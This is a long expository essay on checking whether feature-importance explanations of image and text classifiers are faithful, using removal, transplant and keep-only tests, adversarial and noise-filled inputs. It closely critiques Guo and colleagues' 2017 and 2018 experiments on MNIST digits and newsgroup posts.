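# Testing feature-importance explanations with adversarial and noise-filled inputs

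## What a feature-importance explanation claims and how it can be wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Modern classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples, and their calculations involve too many numbers for anyone to read the reasons for a label directly from them. A feature-importance explanation is meant to supply those reasons afterwards. It ranks or selects features of the input (pixels in an image, words in a text) by how much they contributed to the label, and is usually shown as a heat map over the image or as highlighted words. The highest-ranked features are called the flagged features.

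A feature-importance explanation is a factual claim about a classifier, so it can be false even when it looks sensible. One way to check it is to build new inputs from the features it marks as important and see whether the classifier responds as it should if the explanation is true. To follow such a check, a reader needs to know what a classifier's output means and where the heat maps come from.

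### From input to label

An image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel or three for a colour picture. A text reaches it as a sequence of words, each of which the classifier converts into a list of numbers. From these it computes a score for every class. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where S_c is the score of class c, the probability of that class is

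P_c = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k).

The label is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the classifier's confidence. Scores of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "horse" give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Adding 100 to all three scores would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. High confidence therefore means that one class scored well above the others, not that the input looks much like a member of that class. A classifier without a "none of these" class must still divide 100% among the classes it has.

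### How the explanations are computed

The most direct way to measure a word's importance is to delete it. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) defines importance as the drop in the classifier's confidence in the original label when the word is removed. If removing a word lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.55, the word's importance is 0.35. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the same idea to words, phrases and the network's internal units, and also searched for the smallest set of words whose erasure changes the decision. Scoring single words this way takes one extra run of the classifier per word, which is slow for long texts.

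Gradient methods are faster because one backward pass through the network produces the whole map. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much its pixel matters. A deep network behaves approximately like a weighted sum close to any one image, and Simonyan and colleagues find the weights of that approximation by differentiating the class score with respect to every pixel. The saliency map is bright where a small change to the pixel would move the score most. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes pixel-level maps as tending to be noisy. It also describes a popular alternative, Grad-CAM, which takes gradients at a late layer of the network and gives a coarser map of regions.

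*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model near one input. LIME makes thousands of copies of the input with random words deleted or random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which parts are present, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The linear model has only a few non-zero weights, which LIME presents as the explanation.

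SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), also expresses the output as a sum of contributions, one per feature. It computes each contribution by adding the features one at a time and averaging the feature's effect over every possible order. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given definition of an absent feature, only this average satisfies three conditions together: the contributions sum to the output, absent features contribute zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when its effect on the model grows.

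The methods can disagree even when each is computed correctly. Suppose a film-review classifier gives "positive" a confidence of 0.5 for an empty text, 0.4 for "not", 0.1 for "bad" and 0.8 for "not bad". Deletion gives "not" an importance of 0.7 (0.8 minus 0.1) and "bad" an importance of 0.4 (0.8 minus 0.4). SHAP averages each word's effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. "Bad" lowers the confidence by 0.4 when added first and raises it by 0.4 when added second, so its contribution is zero. "Not" gets 0.3, the entire rise from 0.5 to 0.8. Whether "bad" is important to the label therefore depends on what its presence is compared with.

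In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them depend on such choices, for example about what it means for a feature to be absent. They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The explanation a user gets therefore depends partly on which method they choose.

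All of these methods explain one input at a time, so a claim about a whole class needs its own evidence. Here, "pattern" means a set of features that matter for a whole class according to an explanation. Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to explain single images and a separate technique for classes, which generates an image that scores highly for a class without relying on any particular photograph. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that features that matter globally may not matter for a given input, and vice versa. For example, a classifier may rely on whiskers to recognise most cats but on ears to recognise a particular one.

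### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier relies on, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to people.

In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly, but LIME marked the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" as important, and these come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

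Suppose the classifier labels this invented post "atheism": "Posting again: I see no evidence for God." Most people would accept an explanation that highlights "no evidence for God". But if the classifier based its label on "Posting", that explanation is false, and one that highlights only "Posting" is true, even though it looks broken. Reading the two explanations won't show which is true, but deleting "Posting" and running the classifier again might. The classifier's actual reliance on newsgroup headers also hurt its accuracy on web pages about the two subjects, where those headers are no help. Its accuracy there was 57.3%, not far above chance.

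Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. People who don't know how the model reached its labels can only report whether an explanation convinces them, and anyone who did know would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with explanations than without doesn't help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the maps that highlight punctuation and would do better at their task, even though every map was false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a third quality for this reason, and still describes designing reliable evaluation methods as a challenge.

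The remaining step is to test the claim against the classifier's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg describe heat maps as claims that some parts of the input matter more than others, so researchers can design stress tests for them. They also warn against simply passing or failing a method, because explanations simplify and some input will always expose a mismatch. They would rather know how faithful a method is, and on which inputs.

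### Confident labels on altered and meaningless inputs

Most research on constructed inputs has not been about explanations. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that changes too small for a person to see could alter an image classifier's prediction, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". More broadly, an adversarial input is one that someone builds to make a classifier give a label that people would call wrong.

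*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. The attack computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. In a linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, this shifts the score by ε × m × n, so negligible changes to many pixels add up to a large one. With 150,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the shift is 10.5, enough to overturn almost any lead in the softmax. On MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, a larger ε of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. As its title indicates, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*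 (2026) treats this weakness as normal for a very common type of image classifier, not just for early networks.

The attack uses nearly the same derivative as a saliency map, so we should expect explanations to be vulnerable too. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) reviews studies in which small changes to an input transform the explanation without changing the label, and others in which they change the label but not the explanation.

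An adversarial input usually still looks like something people recognize. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced pathological inputs, which people cannot classify but a classifier labels with high confidence. These "fooling images" look like abstract wallpaper or like nothing recognizable. Their artificial evolution program altered images at random, ran them through the classifier, and kept the highest-confidence image so far for each class. On MNIST, it reached 99.99% confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations.

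The harder trial used a network that had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Images that evolved pixel by pixel, and looked like television static, reached a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though for 45 classes confidence reached 99% or more. Images from a generator that tends to produce symmetry and repetition reached a median of 88.11%. Some of these contain recognisable features of their class once you know the label. The "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "starfish" has the orange of the animal and the blue of the water. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not a whole object. When they removed some of the repeated elements by hand, confidence fell slightly in many images. This is close to a test of which features matter, but the researchers chose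 the elements themselves rather than using an explanation method.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought it unnecessary to evolve the images, at least for simpler datasets. They fed 10,000 images of random noise, which they called rubbish class examples, to an MNIST classifier and counted any prediction made with more than 50% confidence as an error. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the mistakes. The network labelled 45.3% of these mistakes as 5s and none as 8s. Another type of network, whose confidence falls as inputs get further from familiar examples, made no errors on the noise, so the errors depend on the kind of model and are not an inevitable result of having to choose a digit.

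Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, reran the evolutionary attacks on three ImageNet classifiers, the newest designed in 2020, and found that the classifiers could still be fooled. They also added a cruder attack. Starting from a black image, it changes one colour value of one random pixel, keeps the change if confidence in a chosen class rises, and repeats this 50,000 times. Median confidence ended between 96.9% and 99.6%, with less than 4% of the image altered. Retraining the classifiers' final layer to recognise fooling images as a separate class slowed the attack but did not stop it.

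None of this work was designed to test explanations. To test them, researchers have used a simpler constructed input, the original with the features flagged as important erased. Jacovi and Goldberg cite examples from 2016 onwards. *Towards Interrogating Discriminative Machine Learning Models* (2017) approximated a classifier with a mixture of simple regression models to find dominant patterns shared by many examples. Researchers can also build such patterns into new inputs.

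### Three tests on one small image

For a five-by-five-pixel picture of a 7, an explanation might flag the top row as important. Three constructed inputs test this claim, and one of them uses a picture of a 1.

```
a 7          removal      a 1          transplant   keep-only
# # # # #    . . . . .    . . # . .    # # # # #    # # # # #
. . . # .    . . . # .    . . # . .    . . # . .    # . # # .
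. . # . .    . . # . .    . . # . .    . . # . .    . # . . #
. . # . .    . . # . .    . . # . .    . . # . .    # # . # .
. . # . .    . . # . .    . . # . .    . . # . .    . . # . #
```

The removal test blanks the flagged pixels. If the top row made the classifier label this image a 7, the label should change, or at least the confidence should drop. The transplant test copies the flagged pixels into the picture of a 1, and the label should change to 7. The keep-only test leaves the flagged pixels as they are and blanks or randomises the other twenty, and the label should stay 7. These predictions are about the classifier's output, so they can hold even if a person might call the transplanted image a T and the keep-only image a mess.

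Researchers often call the removal test comprehensiveness and the keep-only test sufficiency. The two tests can disagree. Suppose the classifier accepts either a top bar or a bend in the stroke as enough for a 7, and the explanation highlights only the bar. The explanation passes the keep-only test but fails the removal test, because the bend is still there when the bar is gone. Yet the explanation was right that the bar counts. Both tests also replace the removed pixels with some fill, and the resulting image may be unlike anything in the training data.

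A failed prediction can also be ambiguous. Feng and colleagues describe a question-answering model given a passage about where two American football teams practised. It correctly answered "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" with a confidence of about 0.9. Without the word "Broncos", the question doesn't specify a team, yet the model gave the same answer just as confidently. Deletion therefore ranks "Broncos" as unimportant. That ranking looks absurd but accurately describes the model's behaviour, and Feng and colleagues call the problem "not a failure of the interpretation method but of the model itself".

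A successful test can also mislead, by making an explanation look better supported than it is. Suppose an explanation flags a few pixels of a handwritten 5, a researcher fills the rest with random noise, and the label stays 5. This is weak support for the explanation if the classifier often labels pure noise 5, as one network did for nearly half of its noise images. The response always reveals something about how the classifier treats that one input, but it supports the explanation only to the extent that the same response would have been unlikely with the wrong pixels flagged.

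## Inputs built by hand from extracted patterns

In May 2017 Wenbo Guo, Kaixuan Zhang, Lin Lin, Sui Huang and Xinyu Xing, of Pennsylvania State University and Netflix, published *Towards Interrogating Discriminative Machine Learning Models*. They objected that explanations of single inputs do not let a user foresee when a classifier will go wrong. They therefore extracted a pattern for each class, looked for weaknesses the patterns implied, and built inputs by hand to exploit them. They treated success in fooling the classifier as evidence for the patterns, writing that "the exploitability of adversarial (and pathological) samples indicates the correctness of the patterns".

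Guo, Xing and Su (2018) stated the idea in reverse in the slides of a talk, *Scrutinizing the Weakness and Strength of AI System*. They predicted that if the method has selected the correct features, the classifier will misclassify the altered inputs.

### From many regressions to one pattern

The method never looks inside the classifier. It needs only a set of inputs and the classifier's outputs for them, and it searches for simple formulas that reproduce those outputs. The simplest candidate is a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. One regression is too crude for a deep network, so Guo, Zhang and colleagues use several, each of which covers a group of similar inputs. Their formula for this mixture is

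y_i | x_i, Θ ~ sum over j = 1, …, J of π_j N(y_i | x_i · β_j, σ_j²).

x_i is the i-th input, a list of feature values (784 pixel brightnesses for a handwritten digit), and y_i is the classifier's output for it. If the output is a probability P, the method converts it to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), because a weighted sum can take any value, while a probability must lie between 0 and 1. The method uses at most J regressions, indexed by j. β_j is the list of coefficients for regression j, one per feature, and the weighted sum x_i · β_j is that regression's prediction. N(y | m, σ²) is the height at y of a bell curve with centre m and variance σ². The variance σ_j² measures how far outputs typically fall from regression j's prediction. The weight π_j is the share of inputs that regression j covers, and the shares add up to 1. Θ stands for all the unknown parameters, the bar means "given", and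 ~ means "follows the distribution".

A toy case with two pixels shows how the method matches an input to a regression. Suppose two regressions have equal shares, coefficients of (4, 1) and (1, 3), and a σ of 0.5 each. For an image with the first pixel lit and the second dark, they predict log-odds of 4 and 1. If the classifier's confidence is 97.8%, which is 3.8 in log-odds, the first regression misses by 0.2 and the second by 2.8. Under the bell curves, the first is about six million times more likely to be the right one for this image. Its coefficients become the explanation, which marks the first pixel as the more important.

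The original formula allows infinitely many regressions, and capping their number at J makes it computable. The shares come from stick-breaking. The first regression gets a random fraction u_1 of a stick of length 1, the second gets a fraction u_2 of what is left, and the last gets the remainder. Fractions of 0.6 and 0.5 would give three regressions shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Later regressions tend to get small shares, so the mixture keeps only the dominant groups.

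Images cause an extra difficulty, because neighbouring pixels tend to light up together and many pixels are nearly always black. A plain regression has no good way to divide the credit among pixels that always change together. The usual remedy is an elastic net, which in effect charges the regression for its coefficients:

penalty = λ_1 × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values) + λ_2 × (sum of their squares).

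The λ_1 term, known as the lasso, pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. The λ_2 term, known as ridge, spreads credit over correlated pixels, so that they tend to enter or leave the formula together. Guo, Zhang and colleagues allow several pairs of λs, hence the name multiple elastic nets. The balance between the two terms can therefore differ between groups of inputs, from nearly pure lasso to nearly pure ridge. A sampling procedure, Markov chain Monte Carlo, estimates all the unknowns together by repeatedly drawing plausible values for them and recording which regression each input belongs to.

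Many training images share a regression, so a single ranked list of coefficients applies to all of them. The researchers made each digit's pattern by keeping the 150 most important of the 784 pixels and displaying them as a heat map.

The researchers report, as a first sign of success, how closely the mixture reproduces the digit network's outputs. Its root mean square error ranged from 0.0017 for the 2s to 0.0264 for the 1s, while LIME's ranged from 0.1530 to 0.4284. These numbers are less impressive than they look because the researchers fitted each class separately, to that class's own images. A well-trained network gives nearly every training image of a 2 a confidence close to 100%, so a formula that always returned 100% would also have a tiny error.

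Fitting each class separately may also affect the patterns. The formula as printed has no constant term, so it can give every 2 a high score only by putting positive coefficients on pixels that are lit in most 2s. Part of the pattern could then be an outline of the average 2, regardless of what the network relies on. The researchers did find that their maps of single images traced almost the whole contour of each digit, while LIME's traced only part. They considered this an advantage, but a full contour only makes a map more plausible.

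Other explanation methods have gone wrong in this way. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, describe an experiment in which several kinds of saliency map hardly changed when the experimenters reset all the network's parameters. Many of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running this sort of check routinely. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social perception in a dead fish. For the digit patterns, the check would be to run the mixture on a network with random parameters and see how much of the outline remains.

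### Digits moved, turned and replaced by noise

Guo, Zhang and colleagues inferred three possible weaknesses from the heat maps. All the patterns lay in the middle of the image, so the network might recognise only centred digits. Some patterns, such as the one for 1, suggested that the network would still recognise digits rotated by a certain amount, but presumably not by more. The patterns for 4 and 9 looked alike, so the network might confuse those two digits.

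The researchers tested the first two ideas by moving some digits off centre and rotating others. The network misclassified all of these images, with close to 99% confidence. People could easily read a digit that has moved to the side, so these are adversarial inputs, although the changes are large and visible. They describe no test of the resemblance between 4 and 9.

The researchers made the pathological inputs by assigning random values to the strongest parts of a pattern. This puts the noise inside the flagged features, whereas a keep-only test would put it everywhere else. Many of the results looked nothing like digits, yet the network gave them the pattern's label with close to 100% confidence. The researchers concluded that this verifies the importance of the patterns "to some extent".

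The shifted digits were a fair test in one respect. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a falsifiable claim of this kind needs predictable effects of an intervention and clear criteria for success or failure. The claim about centred digits had both, since it would have been wrong if the network had read the shifted digits correctly. But anyone who knew the training data would have made the same prediction without seeing an extracted pattern.

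The makers of MNIST shrank every digit to fit a 20-by-20 box and placed it in a 28-by-28 frame with its centre of gravity in the middle. This was one of the steps that *Cold Case* (2019) set out to recreate. Because the ink is in the middle of the training images, almost any explanation of them will flag pixels there. A network trained only on centred digits also has no examples of off-centre ones to learn from. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) measured how shifting digits affects accuracy, without using an explanation method. Their network scored 99.22% on ordinary test digits and 56.33% on shifted ones.

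A convolutional network's design rarely ensures that it can recognise an object anywhere in an image, although many people have assumed it does because the network applies the same small filters everywhere. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained several such networks on digits, clothing and other objects that always appeared at the left edge of a large black canvas. All the networks learned to classify at least 95% of these images correctly. When the same images appeared elsewhere on the canvas, two well-known designs, AlexNet and VGG16, did no better than chance unless they had first been trained on ordinary photographs. Kauderer-Abrams (2018), in *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained five small designs on MNIST, once on centred digits and once on an equally large set of shifted copies,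 and found that the training set mattered far more than the design. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still describes inconsistent responses to shifted inputs as a problem that needs a remedy.

Another of Mu and Gilmer's results shows how the inference could have gone wrong. After further training on shifted digits, their network classified 99.07% of them correctly. Patterns extracted from this network using the standard centred images would presumably still lie in the middle, because the ink does. By the reasoning of Guo, Zhang and colleagues, one would then wrongly conclude that the network might recognise only centred digits. The position of the pattern is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can handle shifts, even though it happened to suggest the right conclusion in 2017.

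Rotation has the same problem, and the results depend heavily on which examples are chosen. Mu and Gilmer kept their rotations mild enough for people to read the digits easily, and accuracy fell only from 99.22% to 93.73%. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), networks trained on upright digits lost about 55 percentage points of accuracy on rotated ones but still classified around 40% correctly. A researcher who picks images by hand can therefore find rotated digits that a network classifies correctly and others that it misclassifies. Selection matters for shifts too. If a network misclassifies 44% of shifted digits, as Mu and Gilmer's did, ten chosen independently at random would all be misclassified only about once in 4,000 attempts. Ten failures out of ten suggest larger shifts, a weaker network or selective choice, and readers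 can't tell which without a count of everything the researchers tried. Leavitt and Morcos warn that judging by visual examples invites this kind of selection, intended or not.

The noise images are harder to explain away, although their high confidence means little, because Goodfellow and colleagues had already obtained confident labels from pure noise. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) also reports confident labels for images made by shuffling the pixels of real digits, and Gupta and colleagues' attack produced fooling images for all ten digits without using a pattern.

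But arbitrary noise would not keep coming out as the intended digit. Suppose a network labels noise as 0 with probability p_0, as 1 with probability p_1, and so on. For ten noise images, one intended for each digit, the chance that all ten get the intended label is

p_0 × p_1 × … × p_9.

Because the ten probabilities add up to 1, this product is at most one in ten billion, which it reaches when each probability is 1/10. So where the researchers put the noise must have mattered.

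This does not show that the researchers had found the pixels the network relies on most. If a pattern roughly outlines a 2, noise inside it may simply form a ragged 2, and the network would be correct to classify it as a 2, even if some people cannot see the digit. The researchers needed another pattern for comparison, such as the 150 pixels lit most often in training images of a 2, which can be listed without using the network. If noise in those pixels worked just as well, the mixture of regressions would have added nothing.

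### One word replaced in a newsgroup post

The text experiment is smaller but better. Guo, Zhang and colleagues used 1,945 posts from two newsgroups, one about IBM-compatible PC hardware and one about Macintosh hardware. They trained a random forest and a support vector machine (SVM) to tell the groups apart. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the words in a post. An SVM, in its simplest form, gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a post.

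The mixture method then produced four keywords per class for each classifier. For the PC group, the forest's keywords were "dos", "controller", "pc" and "windows", and the SVM's were "ide", "gateway", "dos" and "pc". For the Macintosh group, both classifiers had "mac", "apple" and "quadra" (a Macintosh model), plus "edu" for the forest and "Macintosh" for the SVM.

The researchers took a post that both classifiers confidently assigned to the PC group. Its author recommends a heat sink supplier and ends with a joke about a virus called "MS dos". The researchers replaced "dos" with each of the five words from the two Macintosh lists in turn, and recorded the classifiers' confidence that the post still belonged to the PC group.

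| Word in place of "dos" | Random forest | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| none (original post) | 94.20% | 93.47% |
| mac | 10.80% | 0.01% |
| apple | 13.00% | 1.72% |
| quadra | 16.60% | 0.41% |
| Macintosh | 58.00% (not on its list) | 0.24% |
| edu | 19.70% | 60.47% (not on its list) |

Because there are only two classes, the label changes when the classifier's confidence in it drops below 50%. The label changed in all eight cases where the new word was on that classifier's own list, and in neither of the two cases where it was not. With "Macintosh", the forest's confidence was 58.00% and the SVM's fell to 0.24%. With "edu", the forest's confidence fell to 19.70% and the SVM's was 60.47%.

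This reversal is the best evidence in the paper, because it rules out explanations that would account for either column alone. Both columns use the same post, deleted word and five replacements. If any Macintosh-sounding word were enough to change the label, "Macintosh" would have changed it for the forest. If the post were near the borderline, "edu" would have changed the SVM's label too. Only the list extracted from each classifier predicts both exceptions. The five replacements are all the words on the two Macintosh lists, so the researchers could not have picked convenient ones. If the lists were unrelated to the classifiers' behaviour, the unlisted word would have the weakest effect in both columns only one time in 25 (1/5 × 1/5).

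The forest's column also shows the difference between faithfulness and plausibility. Nearly anyone would choose "Macintosh" over "edu" as the word that marks a post about Macintosh hardware, but they would be wrong about this classifier. "Edu" comes from university e-mail addresses. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, reports that whether the sender belongs to a university is a significant clue for classifiers. It lists "edu" among the ten most informative words for each of four other newsgroups. "Edu" is therefore an accurate keyword even though it looks odd, as is "Posting" in the atheism classifier.

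Part of the drop in confidence comes from deleting "dos", which is on both classifiers' PC lists. Each swap therefore tests removing a word and transplanting one at the same time. The swaps that used unlisted words give a rough idea of how much the deletion matters. Confidence fell by 36 points in the forest with "Macintosh" and by 33 in the SVM with "edu". For an SVM whose confidence is the usual S-shaped function of its summed word weights, log-odds allow a finer split. They fall from 2.66 to 0.43 when "edu" replaces "dos", and to −6.03 when "Macintosh" does. If "edu" carries no weight, losing "dos" accounts for 2.24 of the 8.69 lost in the "Macintosh" swap, and gaining "Macintosh" accounts for the other 6.45.

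That condition may not hold, because an unlisted word may still carry some weight. The researchers also do not discuss that the post already contains "edu" in its headers. A classifier that only records whether a word is present would therefore treat replacing "dos" with "edu" as deleting "dos". If the forest worked this way, deleting "dos" alone would have cut its confidence to 19.70%, and adding "Macintosh" would have raised it to 58.00%. It is hard to see why "Macintosh" should count as evidence for a PC, so the forest probably takes account of how often a word occurs. Deleting "dos" without replacing it would have settled the question.

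The researchers also checked the extracted lists more directly, by comparing them with the words that the forest and the SVM weight most heavily. The top four words were the same for each classifier, with small differences in order for the SVM. In a classifier that adds up word weights, swapping a heavily weighted PC word for a heavily weighted Macintosh word has to lower the score for the PC group, so the swaps partly confirm what the weights had already shown. The digit network has no such list of weights to compare with its patterns, so the success with words does not show whether the pixels are right. A close approximation does not guarantee a correct list either. The mixture's errors on the two text classifiers were between 0.1172 and 0.2449, far larger than on the digits, and it still found the right words.

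A list of words that is right for a class can be wrong as an explanation of one post. In another example, the researchers explained why the forest assigned a post about memory chips to the Macintosh group. Their method listed "mac", "apple", "quadra" and "edu", the same words it listed for the whole class. But "mac" and "quadra" do not appear in the post as printed, so their presence cannot have led to its label. LIME listed "Macintosh", "edu", "apple" and "Re", all of which appear. The researchers found their own keywords "intuitively more distinguishable", which is again a judgement of plausibility. The heat-sink swaps can't show which list is right, because "Macintosh" may matter more in one post than in another.

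The table's main limitation is that it describes a single post, chosen by hand. A short program could make the same swaps in every PC post that contains "dos" and, for comparison, swap in words picked at random from the vocabulary. That would show how often the reversal occurs and how much of the drop would happen with any replacement. The researchers did not do this in 2017, but *Explaining Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which tests the next version of the method on images, does include random baselines.

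## Controlled tests against randomly chosen features

Fooling a classifier with the pixels in a pattern is evidence for the pattern only if other pixels would have worked less well. Two 2018 studies, both with Wenbo Guo as first author, made that comparison. The researchers altered thousands of inputs by a fixed rule, rather than building a few by hand, and counted the resulting labels. They did the same with randomly chosen features.

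### Fifty pixels from a pattern and fifty at random

In *Explaining Deep Learning Models*, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Guo and colleagues applied the mixture of regressions to networks trained on two collections of small greyscale images. For the MNIST digits they used a multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. For Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format, they used convolutional networks. They extracted a pattern of 150 pixels for each class and made four kinds of constructed sample:

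1. Training images with the pattern's top pixels changed. In images of the class, the researchers blanked these pixels, which is a removal test. In images of other classes, they gave the same pixels the average values they have in images of the class, which is a transplant test.
2. The same training images with randomly chosen pixels changed in the same way.
3. New images in which the pattern's top pixels have values typical of the class and all other pixels have random values. This is a keep-only test.
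4. New images made of random values, as a baseline for the keep-only test.

Guo and colleagues measured the positive classification rate, the share of constructed samples that the network assigns to the class being tested. If the pattern is right, changing its pixels should lower the rate in the removal test and raise it in the transplant test, by more than changing random pixels does. They ran the tests with 50, 75, 100, 125 and 150 pixels. For the removal and transplant tests, they drew a random 30% of the images and repeated this 50 times to see how much the rate varied by chance.

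Changing the top 50 or 75 pixels greatly changed the rates, while changing the same number of random pixels had no significant effect. The 95% confidence intervals for the two effects did not overlap. In the keep-only test, about half of the samples built from the top 50 pixels got the intended label, and in some classes the share was much higher. Images with up to 150 randomly filled pixels rarely got the intended label.

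The paper gives 50 pixels as 9% of an image, but the images have 784 pixels, so 50 is 6.4% and 75 is 9.6%. The error understates the result, because the pixels that had this effect were a smaller part of the image than reported.

A more serious problem is that random pixels are a weak baseline on MNIST. Nearly half of each image is the margin around the digit's 20-by-20 box, which is almost always black. Of 50 pixels chosen at random, about 24 will fall in the margin, where blanking does nothing, and many of the rest will fall between the strokes. The transplant test has the same weakness, since the average value of a margin pixel is also black. The experiment therefore shows only that the pattern beats a selection that mostly leaves the digit alone. It doesn't show that the pattern beats 50 pixels picked at random from those that are usually lit in the class.

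The baseline for the keep-only test is unclear because the paper describes it in two ways. Every pixel gets a random value according to the list of procedures, but according to the results section, the researchers randomly filled 50 to 150 pixels, with no mention of what the others contained. If the others stayed black, the baseline images were mostly black while the pattern images were full of noise, so the two differed in more than the choice of pixels. A cleaner baseline would give 50 randomly chosen pixels their typical values for the class and fill the rest with noise, as in the test.

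Under either description, the 50% success rate should be compared with the baseline rate, not with zero. If the baseline images are the same for every class and each gets one of ten labels, the ten positive classification rates add up to 100% and average 10%. The paper calls the baseline rates "extremely low across classes", which can at best mean about 10% on average. A success rate of 50% is then about five times chance. For a class that a network tends to assign to noise, as one network did with the digit 5, 50% could be no better than chance.

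The keep-only images also test a different claim from the 2017 noise images, which had noise inside the flagged pixels. The keep-only images test whether typical values in those pixels are enough to preserve the label when all the other pixels are noise. With 50 pixels, they were enough about half the time. The failures are hard to interpret because 734 noisy pixels might overwhelm even 50 correctly chosen ones.

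### When a test separates explanations and when it barely does

The same paper compares how well the mixture method, LIME and SHAP explain single images. Guo and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 images and used each method to pick the 20 most important segments, or small patches, of each image. For ImageNet photographs, which they classified with a network called VGG16, they used 10 segments. They set the rest of each image to zero, which makes it black, and counted how often the network gave the correct label.

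| Images | Mixture of regressions | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 99.95% | 94.10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 98.32% | 90.10% |
| ImageNet | 85.6% | 66.05% | 14.20% |

On MNIST, the mixture method and LIME differ by 5 images in 10,000. The test is too easy to separate them, because nearly any selection that covers enough of the ink would pass. The digits normally have a black background, so blacking out everything outside the flagged segments leaves a digit that may have a piece missing. As in 2017, LIME's segments covered only part of each digit, and that was evidently enough for the network.

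ImageNet is harder because the network must choose among 1,000 classes, and ten segments of a photograph surrounded by black look little like the photographs it was trained on. Here the methods' scores differ by up to 71 percentage points, so the choice of segments clearly matters. But a method may score well partly because it flags the whole object in one piece, since a cut-out of a cat is easier to recognise than scattered fragments that contain the same evidence.

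The comparison has no random baseline, although the researchers used one for the patterns. SHAP's 94.10% on MNIST might be far better or only slightly better than 20 random segments would achieve. The researchers also counted correct labels rather than labels that matched the network's answer for the full image. If the network mistook a shirt for a coat, segments that faithfully showed why would count as a failure. The perfect score on 10,000 images suggests that the researchers used only images the network classified correctly, which would avoid this problem, but they do not say so.

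The confidence intervals for ImageNet are also puzzling, because they are far too wide for a mean over 10,000 images. The mean probability of the correct label was 69.36% for the mixture method, with a 95% interval from 47.88% to 90.18%, and 47.46% for LIME, with an interval from 31.34% to 68.58%. With 10,000 images, such an interval can extend at most about one point either way. The reported intervals presumably either describe how much individual images varied or come from far fewer images. Their overlap is harmless if they describe variation between images, but if they come from fewer images, the mixture method's advantage over LIME is less certain.

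One photograph in the paper contains both a lion and a tiger cat. The mixture method's explanation for the label "lion" included parts of the lion but also the cat's whiskers, which looks like a mistake. With only the flagged segments visible, the network's confidence in "lion" was 78.51%, but it fell to 20.31% when the whiskers were also removed. The whiskers therefore contributed to the label, at least in this reduced image, and leaving them out would have made the explanation less faithful, even though it would have looked more plausible. Removing other segments of the same size, one at a time, would have shown whether the whiskers mattered unusually much or whether any further removal would have lowered the network's confidence because the image was already mostly black.

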